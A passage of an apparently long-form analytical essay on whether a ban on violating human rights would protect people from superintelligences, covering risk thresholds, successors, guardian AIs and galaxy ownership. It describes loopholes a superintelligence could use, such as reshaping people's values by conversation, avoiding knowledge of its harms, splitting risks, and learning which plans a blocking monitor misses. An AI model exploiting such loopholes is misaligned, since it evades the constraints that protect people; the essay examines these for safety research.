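Greenblatt instead counts scanning a person's brain without her consent as death unless she would be fine with it on reflection. This is a reasonable way to decide how bad an outcome is, but a weak rule for an agent that must respect rights. A buyer does not come to own a house just because its owner would have agreed to sell if asked. A superintelligence could also be confidently wrong about what billions of people would accept on reflection, and nobody could undo the scans.

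Reflection doesn't help either if the AI has already changed the person who reflects. Greenblatt also counts it as death when someone is modified without informed consent to have wildly different preferences, such as by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. Twenty years of conversation could have a similar effect, even if the person agreed to every step and approved of the result. To count this as a violation, the ban would have to depend on what she would have thought at the start if she had seen where the conversations were leading. But people also change their values for good reasons, and by this standard a good education might violate the rights of a student who would have objected at the start to the values she ended up with.

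Human law deals with unequal bargaining partly through safeguards such as cooling-off periods and independent advice. A patient AI would lose very little by waiting, so it could easily agree to a cooling-off period. Advice would be useful only if the adviser could understand the AI's strategy, which probably means the adviser would have to be another superintelligence. If every superintelligence has alien goals, people would have to hire one of them and hope that a contract kept it loyal.

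### People who are not yet born

The ban covers only existing persons. The longest life on record lasted 122 years, so without life-extending medicine, the ban would protect nobody after about 120 years. Children born in the meantime would have only indirect protection. For example, a mother who owns a farm has the right to leave it to her daughter, and an AI that took it from the daughter would arguably violate the mother's right. But the mother cannot leave her daughter a right not to be killed, so the ban would not protect the daughter's life in the same way.

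The obvious fix is to extend the ban to everybody from birth. It would then last as long as people kept having children, but it would not require AIs to preserve conditions in which people wanted children. Not conceiving a child violates nobody's rights, so AIs could give away perfect contraception and offer companions more agreeable than any spouse. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would dwindle to a handful after about 33 generations, or a thousand years. If everybody stopped having children at once, humanity would die out within a lifetime. An AI with other galaxies to use could easily wait in either case. Greenblatt does not count it as extinction if well-informed humans decide to cease to exist. But if AIs had been designing people's lives for centuries, it would be hard to know whether people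 had decided this for themselves.

A ban that protects people only from birth would also let an AI bury a bomb today that explodes in two hundred years, because the bomb would harm nobody alive now. The ban should therefore cover present acts that will kill whoever is alive later. But a ban that covered every later harm would forbid too much. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that nearly everything anybody does leads indirectly to harm. Somebody who drives to the shops delays other drivers a little, which changes when they get home and eventually which children are conceived, and some of those children will grow up to cause fatal accidents. If doing harm matters more than doing good, a person who wants to avoid wrongdoing should do as little as possible. This is the Paralysis Argument, which they direct against moral theories that contain constraints on harm.

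*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* replies that defenders of constraints must accept this conclusion only if they must also accept anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong. Most reject that view and can reject paralysis for similar reasons. The paper also points out that, by Mogensen and MacAskill's reasoning, any act that makes a long human future more likely is almost certainly wrong. A superintelligence that took a ban on harming future people too literally might draw the same conclusion. It could then comply fully with the ban by arranging, with everyone's consent, for no more people to be born.

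### No duty to help

About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence could probably cure. The ban gives it no reason to cure them. Barrington describes an imaginary agent with an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives, and a superintelligence under the ban is in the same position. The ban forbids it to push an asteroid towards Earth but doesn't require it to stop one that is already on its way.

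The line between harming and failing to help would become harder to draw as AIs rebuilt the solar system. Dismantling Mercury or mining the asteroid belt would slightly alter many orbits. If an asteroid hit Earth a century later, the AIs might have caused the collision unintentionally. People might also be unable to deflect the asteroid if AIs owned the space around Earth and refused to let a mission pass. An AI that controlled everything beyond the atmosphere could no longer plausibly call the collision a natural disaster in which it had played no part.

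The ban also doesn't require one superintelligence to stop another from violating rights. If one malfunctions and begins attacking cities, the others are allowed to intervene, and those that want secure property might do so for their own sake, but they don't violate anyone's rights by staying out.

People could buy help. Tarsney (2018) notes in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that absolute constraints can require acts, such as keeping a valid promise, as well as forbid them. If the superintelligences' ban covers breaking contracts, an AI that sold people protection from asteroids would have to provide it. People would need to make this bargain while they still owned something an AI wanted, and word it to cover their descendants.

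Superintelligences could also have a general duty of aid, and keeping eight billion people healthy would take a negligible share of the stars. But a duty to save lives that was as absolute as the ban would conflict with it whenever the only way to save five people was to kill one. It would also have no limit, because an AI can always do more to reduce somebody's chance of dying. Both problems would disappear if the duty ranked below the ban and AIs had to spend only a fixed share of their resources on it. Of the reasons considered so far for superintelligences to agree on rights, only Gewirth's argument supports such a duty.

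### Acts that might violate a right

A superintelligence will seldom be certain that an act harms nobody. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that such uncertainty is a serious problem for any moral theory with absolute prohibitions. Huemer sets out the choices such a theory has when an act has a probability p of being of a kind that is always wrong.

If the theory forbids the act whenever p is above zero, it forbids nearly everything, because almost any act has some tiny chance of killing someone. If it forbids the act only when p is 1, it forbids almost nothing, because hardly anything is certain. The remaining option is a threshold t between 0 and 1. Above t, the theory forbids the act however good the results would be, and below t, good results can justify the risk.

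Jackson and Smith object to the threshold with a case about two skiers, which Tarsney retells. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier who endangers it. Killing a murderer to defend his victims is right, but killing an innocent person is always wrong, and the skiers may not know what they are doing. If the threshold is 10% and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent, then shooting the first is permissible, and so is shooting the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so shooting both is forbidden.

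Huemer gives a more familiar version. Any criminal justice system that punishes people without being certain they are guilty will eventually punish someone innocent. If knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong, it seems wrong to set up such a system.

A superintelligence would face these conditions routinely. Suppose it carries out a billion industrial operations, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody. Each operation's risk is far below any sensible threshold, yet the chance of at least one death is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63%. A threshold for each act therefore does not limit the total number of deaths.

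Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend the threshold in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008). They argue that it can avoid the skier problem if constraints rest on what each individual is entitled to object to. The first skier can object to the risk that he is innocent and gets shot, but not to the same risk to the second skier. Each skier's own risk is only 8%, so on this view shooting both is permissible.

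This works for two skiers, but not for a superintelligence that puts everybody on Earth at risk. If it imposed an independent one-in-a-million chance of death on each of eight billion people, about 8,000 would probably die, although no individual would have much reason to object. If it instead took a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody at once, each person would have the same reason to object. A threshold for individual risk treats both cases the same and permits them unless it is below one in a million.

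Tarsney tries to derive the threshold from a principle of rational choice that is hard to dispute. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose an AI can choose between a safe plan and a more profitable one that has a probability p of violating a right. Following Tarsney's example, the possible results from worst to best are a violation, the safe plan when no right was at stake, the profitable plan when no right was at stake, and the safe plan when it prevented a violation. The safe plan gives a result at least as good as harmless profit with probability p, and the profitable plan does so with probability 1 − p. The safe plan therefore dominates when p is at least 0.5.

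That derivation answers the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary, but the threshold is very high. Stochastic dominance would not stop a superintelligence from taking a 49% chance of killing everybody. Tarsney accepts that this is only a minimum and that stronger principles of caution might apply, especially to serious constraints. He also avoids the skier problem by assessing each choice separately, so that shooting both skiers needs no assessment of its own. As a result, somebody who could shoot the skiers separately may kill both with a single bullet, while somebody whose only option is the single bullet may not, which he admits is very counterintuitive. The approach again puts no limit on the total when it is applied to a billion operations.

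Barrington's solution is to count expected violations. The AI multiplies the probability of each possible killing by the number of people killed and rounds the total to the nearest multiple of some small number. If that number is 0.1, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing one person rounds to zero, and the AI acts on ordinary reasons. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people comes to eight expected deaths, so the ban applies. Barrington contrasts this with views that ignore all sufficiently small probabilities and so treat these two risks alike. Barrington's earlier thesis, *Deontological decision theory* (2022), argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally. One reason is that a 1% chance of disaster can be divided into a hundred more specific disasters with a 0.01% chance each, and an agent that ignored each of them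 would ignore the entire 1% chance.

Barrington notices that an AI could still split one killing into many small risks, and suggests that the rounding should become finer as the AI uses up its allowance. A superintelligence that intended to act for billions of years would then have to take smaller and smaller risks. It might, for example, limit itself to half of its total allowance in the first century, a quarter in the second, and so on. But each superintelligence would have its own allowance, so a thousand of them would together impose a thousand times the risk.

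The table compares the rules for an AI that must not kill. Rules that need a threshold use 1%, and Barrington's rounding is set to the nearest 0.1.

| Rule | One act with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing one person | One act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody | A billion acts, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk at all | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
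| No certain killing | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| No act with a risk above 1% | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| No person put at a risk above 1% (Aboodi and colleagues) | Permits | Permits | Permits, if the risks fall on different people |
| Rounded expected killings (Barrington) | Permits | Forbids | Forbids the later acts, if the rounding becomes finer |

Barrington's rule gives the best protection without bringing everything to a halt, but it has a strange consequence. In his example, Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the next chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger kills Amber, and holding back leads to many other deaths. If it is empty, pulling only frightens her, and holding back does no harm. The rule rounds a 1% risk of killing one person to zero, so Ronnie should pull if enough lives depend on it. Yet he would be forbidden to pull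 if he knew the chamber was loaded, and he would have no reason to if he knew it was empty.

Barrington accepts this and argues that Ronnie's uncertainty is too small to trigger the duty but large enough for the benefit to count. But this gives an AI a reason not to find out whether its actions will harm anyone. If it learned which of its factories was going to poison a town, the ban would make it close that factory, but without that information the risk from each factory might count as zero. The ban would protect people much better if it also required the AI to investigate the harm it might do.

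### Gains large enough to override a right

Threshold deontology holds that people have rights, but that a large enough gain can override them. This threshold applies to the stakes, whereas those above applied to probability. In a simple version, killing one innocent person is wrong unless it saves at least a thousand others. Many people find this more plausible than Nozick's strict view, which may forbid killing one person even to save a million.

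The danger of this exception depends on what a superintelligence counts as a gain. Paperclips have no moral value, so an AI that wanted only paperclips could not use them to justify a killing. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with happiness might be more dangerous. Barrington draws on Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's suggestion that future technology could create beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. In Barrington's example, the resources that make a hundred humans happy could instead support a million such beings, each ten times as happy. That is 100,000 times as much happiness, so simply adding up happiness would justify replacing everybody on Earth.

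A defender of the threshold can reply that only disasters for existing people should count towards it, so benefits to beings who do not exist yet would never justify a killing. This closes the largest loophole, but a superintelligence might still predict a war that would kill a billion people and conclude that it should kill a thousand to prevent it. Its predictions could be excellent, but people would have no way to check them before the killing started.

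Barrington's case for absolute duties rests partly on this inability to check. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that we would really want an AI to kill millions of people. Suppose also that one AI in a hundred has badly wrong goals, and that one in a thousand of those wants to kill millions. An AI that wants to kill millions is then about ten thousand times more likely to have wrong goals than to be right. Its designers would do better to ban the act in advance, even if they believe it could be justified in some rare case. But a superintelligence deciding for itself whether to accept the ban might reply that it had checked its goals and found nothing wrong with them.

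Barrington represents an absolute duty by giving each act a duty score and a value score. The AI compares rounded duty scores first and uses value only to break ties, so no amount of value can outweigh a larger violation. He prefers this to making an AI believe that humans are more valuable than any number of happier beings, because an intelligent system would draw further conclusions from that belief. For example, it might decide that humans are valuable because of their DNA, and replace people with a larger number of unconscious creatures that have the same DNA.

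He suggests two ways to train such an AI. One is to punish it for taking forbidden risks even when they turn out well. An AI doctor that prescribed a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient would get a bad score even if the patient recovered. The other is to train two systems, one that proposes plans and one that blocks those with unacceptable risks. The proposing system would learn to expect the blocks and stop suggesting such plans. But the loophole problem could arise again if it also learned which harmful plans the blocking system fails to recognise.

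Some researchers expect advanced AIs to abandon absolute duties, because an agent that does not maximise expected value can end up with less than it could have had. Barrington replies that his AI is not trying to get the most value by whatever means, and that training penalises violations. That is a good answer while training continues. But a superintelligence will also build other AIs, and unless its duty covers their violations, it could obey the ban and still build successors that do not.

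### Guardians on space probes

Those successors might be millions of light-years away when they broke the ban. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) that nobody could enforce rules over such distances by punishing offenders. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each would prefer to leave the response to somebody else. Forethought takes up a suggestion from the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a plan for managing the arrival of superintelligence, and proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a guardian AI.

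The guardian would always be stronger than everyone else in the colony its probe founded. It would monitor industry and the creation of new superintelligences, and let no probe leave without a copy of the guardian. It would enforce only a few rules. Colonies would have to respect property, and they could not do anything that might destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale. The second rule is partly meant to prevent false vacuum decay, a speculative event in which a bubble would spread at the speed of light and destroy all particles. Within these limits, colonies could govern themselves. They could also ask the guardian to enforce contracts with distant partners, and it might collect taxes for public goods.

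Forethought proposes guardians and a code mainly for colonies founded by people, but both would also be useful to people on Earth if AIs took everything else. The ban protects people on Earth only as long as every later generation of AIs accepts it, and some could drift away from it over millions of years. Guardians would stop any colony that did so from returning to seize Earth. The code goes beyond the ban in one respect, since the ban protects only humans and would allow an AI to fill a galaxy with suffering minds.

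The code would be hard to write. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* welcomes the supplement's admission that even torture and slavery are difficult to define and that superintelligences might have to help. A guardian for Earth would need equally precise rules about blocked sunlight, persuasion and risk. If the superintelligences supplied those rules, they would be writing their own constraints.

Forethought acknowledges other drawbacks. A bad code could become permanent, a flaw shared by every guardian would endanger all the colonies at once, and the surveillance would have to be extensive. Forethought suggests that guardians could use different designs, although each added design raises the chance that at least one is flawed, and that they could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had cut the galaxies off from one another. It would probably oppose its own proposal without a strong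 guarantee that the guardians would enforce only the narrow code. In the Earth-only outcome, the superintelligences would build the guardians, so people would need a way to check that guarantee without having to trust the superintelligences.

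## Who is entitled to resources that nobody owns

Guardians on space probes could enforce property rights across the galaxies, but only after someone had settled who owned what. A ban on violating rights does not by itself stop a superintelligence from taking Andromeda, because nobody owns it. The ban would stop this if people already had a claim to Andromeda, even one they had never used. Whether they do depends on how an unowned thing comes to belong to someone, which philosophers call original acquisition.

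Every later claim to own something depends on how it was first acquired. Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights* asks whether any transfer can be fully justified if the first acquisition was not, and notes that some property on Earth was once stolen. Galaxies have no such history, so the first claim to each could still be just. But theories of original acquisition disagree so widely that humans could be entitled to none of the reachable galaxies or nearly all of them, depending on which theory is right.

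### Being first

Roman law gave unowned things to whoever took them first. Justinian's *Institutes*, a legal textbook from 533, applies this rule to wild animals, birds and fish, on the ground that natural reason gives an ownerless thing to its first taker.

The rule doesn't define what counts as taking. In 1513 Vasco Núñez de Balboa waded into the Pacific and claimed it and the lands around it for the Spanish crown. Jean-Jacques Rousseau asked in *The Social Contract* (1762) whether this was enough to dispossess everybody who lived there. He thought a first occupant had to work the land to gain title, and that a ceremony was not enough. On that view, nobody could acquire the Andromeda galaxy just by claiming it.

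A New York court faced the same problem in 1805, in *Pierson v. Post*. Post was chasing a fox with his hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court gave the fox to Pierson, ruling that a hunter does not own a wild animal he is chasing until he captures it or wounds it so badly that it cannot escape. By this standard, sending a probe toward a galaxy gives its owner no title to the galaxy until the probe arrives.

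Speed would then matter more than an early start. Ignoring the expansion of space, a galaxy a billion light-years away takes about 1.02 billion years to reach at 98% of the speed of light and 1.01 billion at 99%. The faster probe would win even if it left ten million years later. Forethought warns that such a rule could lead people to race, using up stars to push more and more probes closer to the speed of light. In the worst case, the race would destroy much of what they were racing for, and it would favour whoever cared only about acquiring more.

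According to *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay published by Forethought, a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority by seizing unowned resources in the solar system. The essay mentions a billionfold gain in energy, roughly the ratio of the Sun's output to the sunlight that Earth receives.

Under first occupancy, humans would own no galaxies in the Earth-only outcome. They might own a few plots on the Moon and Mars, since people have walked on one and landed machines on the other. The theory gives latecomers little reason to accept this result. Its best defence is that it settles disputes easily, since everybody can see who arrived first. That defence is more persuasive when different people have a chance of arriving first in different places, but a superintelligence would arrive first almost everywhere.

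Claimants have also divided between themselves things that neither had reached, as Spain and Portugal did in the Treaty of Tordesillas. The two crowns signed it within 15 months of Columbus's return, without maps of what they were dividing, and exempted only territory under Christian monarchs. *Carving up the future* warns that people may make decisions about the cosmos just as fast. Superintelligences could agree to divide the galaxies in a similar way, but under *Pierson v. Post* their agreement would bind only those who signed it.

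### Mixing labour with stars

John Locke, in the fifth chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), assumes that God gave the earth to humankind in common. He then explains how one person could own part of it without everyone else's consent. He argues that each person owns her body and therefore her labour. When she gathers acorns or encloses a field, she mixes that labour with something from the common stock. Nobody else has a right to her labour, so nobody else has a right to the thing that now contains it.

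Locke holds that anyone who takes unowned resources must leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition philosophers call the Lockean proviso, and must not take more than she can use before they spoil.

The argument that people come to own unowned things by working on them is weak. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just loses the juice. He also asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars acquires the patch, the whole planet or the whole uninhabited universe. A superintelligence would most plausibly acquire only the stars it has built around. A large galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so an AI that had just arrived at one edge would need at least 100,000 years to build around the farthest stars, and anybody else could claim those in the meantime.

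Locke's theory also leaves open who owns an AI's labour. He writes that the turf his servant has cut and the grass his horse has eaten become his own property. Current law treats an AI as property, as Salib and Goldstein point out, so by Locke's reasoning its labour would give the galaxies to the company or person that owned it. An AI that kept them for itself would be taking somebody else's property. But if the AI owns itself, as Locke thinks people do, it also owns its labour, and the galaxies would be its own. Who is entitled to them therefore depends partly on whether anyone can own a superintelligence.

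If AIs do own themselves, the proviso limits how much they may take. Locke compares an early landowner to a man who drinks from a river and leaves the whole river for the next person. Taking the first galaxy out of four billion is much like taking that drink. If the AIs left people the Milky Way, with its hundred billion or more stars, each of the 8.3 billion people now alive would have at least 12 stars. That could count as enough, and the stars are as good as any others. Humans would have only one galaxy in four billion, but that is far more than they would have in the Earth-only outcome.

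Locke's rule against spoilage favours whoever is ready to use the stars. Nearly all starlight now streams into empty space, which Locke would probably call waste. An AI could therefore argue that taking galaxies is better than leaving them untouched for people who have no plans for them. People could reply that turning galaxies into paperclips is also waste, since Locke limits taking to what serves some advantage of life. But he also allows people to hoard gold and diamonds because durable things do not spoil, and steel paperclips would last a long time too.

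Locke adds a duty that Nozick's theory lacks. In the *First Treatise* he holds that charity entitles a person to part of another's surplus if she has no other way to survive. Superintelligences that took the stars on Locke's terms would owe starving people food, which the ban on rights violations does not require.

### Nozick's baseline

Nozick thought that a strict reading of "enough, and as good" would forbid all private property in anything that eventually runs out. Suppose people take plots of land one after another until none is left for Z. Y, who took the last plot, left Z without enough, so Y was wrong to take it. But then X, who took the plot before that, left Y with nothing she could rightly take, so X was wrong too. The same reasoning applies to everyone back to A, who took the first plot. Since only about four billion galaxies are reachable, it would also forbid anyone, human or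 AI, to take the first galaxy.

In chapter 7 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick distinguishes two ways that taking something unowned can make another person worse off. It can remove her chance to acquire the thing herself, or it can leave her unable to use freely what she could use before. He prohibits only the second kind of harm. Taking something unowned is permissible if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed unowned and open to everybody's use. A taker who would make somebody worse off may still take it if he compensates her.

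Under the proviso, the taking is just if every protected person ends up at least as well off as she would have been if the galaxies had stayed unowned. Nozick admits that fixing this baseline needs more investigation than he gives it, and the human share of the galaxies depends mostly on the baseline and on who is protected.

Suppose first that P contains only the people alive now, and that B counts only what they could do for themselves. Voyager 1 travels at about 17 kilometres a second and would need about 75,000 years to reach the distance of the nearest star. With current technology, then, living people lose nothing when an AI takes a galaxy. Even a person with 60 years to live and a ship that travels at 80% of the speed of light could go at most 80 light-years, a trip that would take 60 years for her and 100 years on Earth. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year near the Sun,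 so roughly 8,600 stars would be within her reach. If she stayed on Earth and sent a probe at the same speed, she could live to see pictures only from within about 27 light-years, a region with about 300 stars, because the signal would also need time to return.

On this reading, the AIs could take every other galaxy and owe people almost nothing. Curing one disease might be enough to compensate for the stars close to the Sun. A cure for ageing would probably be more than enough, but it would also give people some use for distant galaxies, because they might live for a billion years. They could then complain that the AIs had taken those galaxies while only the AIs could keep people alive long enough to reach them.

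Suppose P includes later generations. If the galaxies stayed unowned, people's descendants might settle all of them over billions of years, so taking every galaxy would deprive those descendants of nearly everything. The ban in the Earth-only outcome protects only existing persons, so the superintelligences could dismiss this complaint, but they could not cite Nozick in support. In his regress, the latecomer Z has the same standing as everyone before her. He also lists the protection of future persons among the ways private property can leave non-owners no worse off, since some owners save resources to sell later.

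A defender of the AIs can give a better reply by appealing to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Small delays change which children are conceived, so if humans had settled the galaxies, almost nobody born afterwards would be the same person as anybody born in the Earth-only outcome. The taking therefore doesn't make the settlers worse off, because they never exist, or the people later born on Earth, because they would not have been born without it.

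If this reply were right, a bomb that explodes in two hundred years would harm nobody, provided that burying it also changes who is born. The natural response in both cases is to protect whoever is alive at the time. Somebody born on Earth in the year 3000 would then have the same liberty to use unowned things that people have now, and she could object that superintelligences had ended that liberty before she was born.

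Nozick's proviso also continues to apply after someone has acquired a resource. In his example, a man who rightly owns one of several water holes in a desert may not charge whatever he likes if all the others dry up, even though that is not his fault. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and in about a billion years Earth will probably be too hot for people. If superintelligences owned every other place where humans could live, Earth would be like one of the dry water holes, and the proviso would forbid the AIs from shutting people out. Earth's inhabitants would then have a right to be rescued, even if they have no claim to any galaxy now.

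The baseline could also be lower than either reading suggests, because superintelligences can use unowned galaxies too. If an AI would have reached a star first and used it up anyway, people lose nothing when it claims the star as property. But an AI's claim to a star differs from Nozick's example of a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available materials and refuses to sell it cheaply. The researcher leaves nobody worse off, because the drug wouldn't exist without the work. The galaxies would still exist without superintelligences, and only the means of reaching them would be missing.

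Nozick's remarks on patents offer a way to treat galaxies that AIs reach before humans could. He suggests that a patent should last roughly as long as someone else would have taken to make the same invention independently. Suppose that humans without superintelligence would have launched equally fast probes a thousand years later. Ord estimates that about three galaxies become unreachable each year, so the delay would have put some 3,000 galaxies beyond human reach, and humans would have reached nearly all the rest a thousand years after the AIs did. Under the patent rule, the AIs' exclusive claim to each galaxy would last a thousand years from their arrival, though the journey there would have taken millions or billions of years. If humans could never have built the probes, the claim would be permanent.

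The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen objected in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Nozick compares a taking only with a world in which the thing stays unowned. For example, A and B each get 10 from common land. A encloses it, organises the work better, ends up with 30 and gives B 11. B has gained 1, so Nozick permits the enclosure. But B could have enclosed the land and had the 30 herself, or the two could have owned it jointly, and Nozick ignores both possibilities. Humans would be in B's position if AIs took the galaxies and sent them a cure for cancer. A defender of Nozick can reply that B never had a right to be the one who encloses the land, but neither did A, and the theory gives no reason to favour A except that A acted first.

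### Equal shares

Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but hold that natural resources belong to everybody in some equal way. Hillel Steiner argues in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that each person has a right to an equal share of what was originally unowned. Peter Vallentyne's introduction to *Left-Libertarianism and Its Critics* (2000) describes one arrangement in which people may take more than an equal share if they pay the others for the excess. Under that rule, a superintelligence could take every galaxy if it paid humans for their share.

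Four billion galaxies divided among 8.3 billion people comes to about half a galaxy each, or some 48 billion stars. The result changes greatly if other minds count as persons:

| Who has a share | Galaxies per person | Galaxies for all living humans |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 billion humans | 0.48 | 4 billion |
| Humans and 100 superintelligences | 0.48 | All but 48 |
| Humans and a trillion digital minds | 0.004 | 33 million (0.8%) |
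| Humans and a quadrillion digital minds | 0.000004 | 33,000 (0.0008%) |

Even in the last row, each human would own about 400,000 stars. An equal division would give humans more than they keep in the Earth-only outcome unless there were at least about 1.7 × 10³⁹ digital minds. That threshold is the number of humans divided by the fraction of all starlight that reaches Earth, 5 × 10⁻³⁰.

The second row treats each superintelligence as one person, however much hardware it runs on. If copies counted separately, an AI could make a trillion of them before the division and take nearly everything. The Foresight Institute's *Space Development Property Rights Legal Considerations*, a summary of talks on property in space, raises a similar problem with paying people an equal dividend from natural resources. People could have more children or migrate to gain shares, so everyone has to be counted at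 a single moment, which excludes everybody born afterwards. The count would also have to treat copies of an AI as one claimant, which becomes harder to justify as the copies become more different from each other.

Michael Otsuka offers a different measure in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003). He allows a person to take unowned resources only if everyone else can take an equally advantageous share, and he measures advantage by how well people could live with what they get. Somebody who needs more resources because of a disability can therefore take more. A digital mind would probably need much less than a human. If it could live equally well on a thousandth of the resources, each human share would have to be a thousand times as large as a digital one. With 8.3 billion humans and a trillion digital minds, humans would get 89% of the galaxies, instead of the 0.8% they would get if all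 shares were the same size.

Otsuka's rule would thus give the smallest shares to Barrington's super-happy beings because they are so easy to satisfy, whereas maximising total happiness would justify replacing everybody on Earth with them. A paperclip maximiser might receive nothing if it has no well-being that a larger share could improve.

The equal-shares theory would also apply to Earth, since nobody made it either. A trillion digital minds with equal claims could demand over 99% of the value of its land and minerals. People with 33 million galaxies could easily compensate them, but people left with only Earth could not. Nobody can consistently use this theory to claim a share of the stars while insisting that Earth already belongs entirely to humans.

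### Provisional title

Immanuel Kant thought that neither arriving first nor working the land could give someone final ownership of it. In the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that cultivating land is only a sign that somebody has taken it, and that other signs take less effort. Taking possession of land puts everybody else under a duty to keep off it, and Kant thought that only the united will of everybody could impose such a duty, not one person's will alone.

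Kant holds that people may take land and exclude others from it before any government exists, but their title is provisional, and they must be willing to join the others under common laws. He says the title remains provisional until the agreement extends to the whole human race. In his theory, the agreement is a test of whether everybody could consent to a law, so it does not require an actual vote.

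Superintelligences that accepted Kant's view could send out probes and hold galaxies, but they could not treat their ownership as final. Kant does not specify what share humans should get. People would be entitled to a division they could agree to, and until there was one, they could contest any other. An AI might claim that anybody could reasonably accept humans keeping only Earth, because no living person could use a distant galaxy. People who care about their descendants could answer that they would never agree to shut those descendants out of the universe.

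A provisional owner of land can return it if the final agreement goes against her, but an AI that had used up a galaxy could not return it. The AI should therefore reach an agreement before it starts using up stars. At Ord's rate, fifty years of negotiation would mean losing about 150 galaxies out of four billion. That is a small loss in exchange for final title, although an AI that can take the galaxies without title may not care about having it.

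Kant's reason for requiring an agreement also applies only to people who can reach one another. He writes that people cannot avoid one another because they share the surface of a sphere, whereas on an endless plane they could scatter and never form a community. The expansion of space will eventually cut distant galaxies off from each other, leaving their inhabitants like people scattered across that plane. But everyone who might claim those galaxies starts out on or near Earth, where an agreement is still possible.

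### The Outer Space Treaty

International law addresses this question, at least for governments. Article I of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which more than a hundred countries have joined, declares that the exploration and use of space shall be "the province of all mankind". Article II bars countries from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means".

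The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of "space resources"* explains these articles through the Roman idea of things common to all, such as light and air, which everybody may use but nobody can acquire as a whole. Lawyers place the high seas in the same category. On the majority view, the treaty also rules out private ownership of celestial bodies, although some people see a loophole because Article II mentions only national appropriation. But Article VI requires governments to authorise and supervise what their citizens do in space and counts this as national activity, so a company's claim would be its government's claim too.

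The main dispute is over whether people can own what they take from a celestial body. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty doesn't mention resources, and many lawyers conclude that a company may keep what it extracts but not own the ground. A 2015 United States law gives private parties this right, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters of these laws compare mining an asteroid to fishing. Locke thought that a fish from the ocean belonged to whoever caught it, though the ocean itself remained common. The commentary on Luxembourg's draft law relies on a nineteenth-century jurist who made the same point about fish and shellfish.

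The Space Review objects that minerals, unlike fish, don't replenish themselves. Extracting everything useful from a small asteroid may also mean occupying all of it, which looks like the appropriation that Article II forbids. A country that counts resources as part of its wealth might be appropriating them too. The Space Review still expects the permissive interpretation to prevail because powerful countries want it, but says it won't be binding custom until somebody extracts, prices and sells resources. It reports that only Japan has so far authorised a mission for this purpose.

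The fishing comparison fails at the scale of a superintelligence. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would be built out of Mercury, and a miner who removes all of a planet has appropriated it, whatever the pieces are called in law. The swarm would also capture all of a star's light, and the Romans used light as an example of something that nobody can acquire as a whole. The Space Review quotes a definition that would help an AI. It defines a celestial body as a natural object that nobody can artificially move from its orbit, so fewer things would count as celestial bodies as technology improved.

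The treaty also applies awkwardly to AIs because it regulates states. Under Article VIII, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, and the spacecraft's owner keeps ownership of it and of anything the owner builds on a celestial body. In current law a superintelligent probe is therefore equipment, and the country that supervises its owner is responsible for whatever it does in space. An AI that had escaped its owner would be stolen or lost property with no legal standing to claim a star. If governments recognised AIs as persons, the treaty would treat them like any other private operator. But any country may withdraw on one year's notice, and the treaty's rights belong to countries, so a superintelligence that respected only the rights of individual people could ignore it.

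The 1979 Moon Agreement goes further, declaring the Moon and the rest of the solar system, along with their resources, the common heritage of mankind. It calls for an international body to share the benefits of mining fairly among countries. Fewer than twenty countries have joined, and the United States, Russia and China have not. The agreement covers only the solar system, but if its principle applied more widely, AIs could use the galaxies only under terms that gave all countries a fair share of the proceeds. Neither treaty specifies how large a share humans should get. Under both, humans would not own the galaxies but would have a right to benefit from them, and AIs would not satisfy that right by filling a galaxy with paperclips.

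### Tickets to the galaxies

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* offered a detailed plan in which people would divide the universe among themselves. Six people wrote it, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, including Greenblatt, who also wrote the fatality estimates for an AI takeover. They recommend a scenario in which the United States and China jointly slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. By then the AI systems are trustworthy, and they consult human governments about settling space. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains that the team moved the space material into an epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement because they feared that discussing auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

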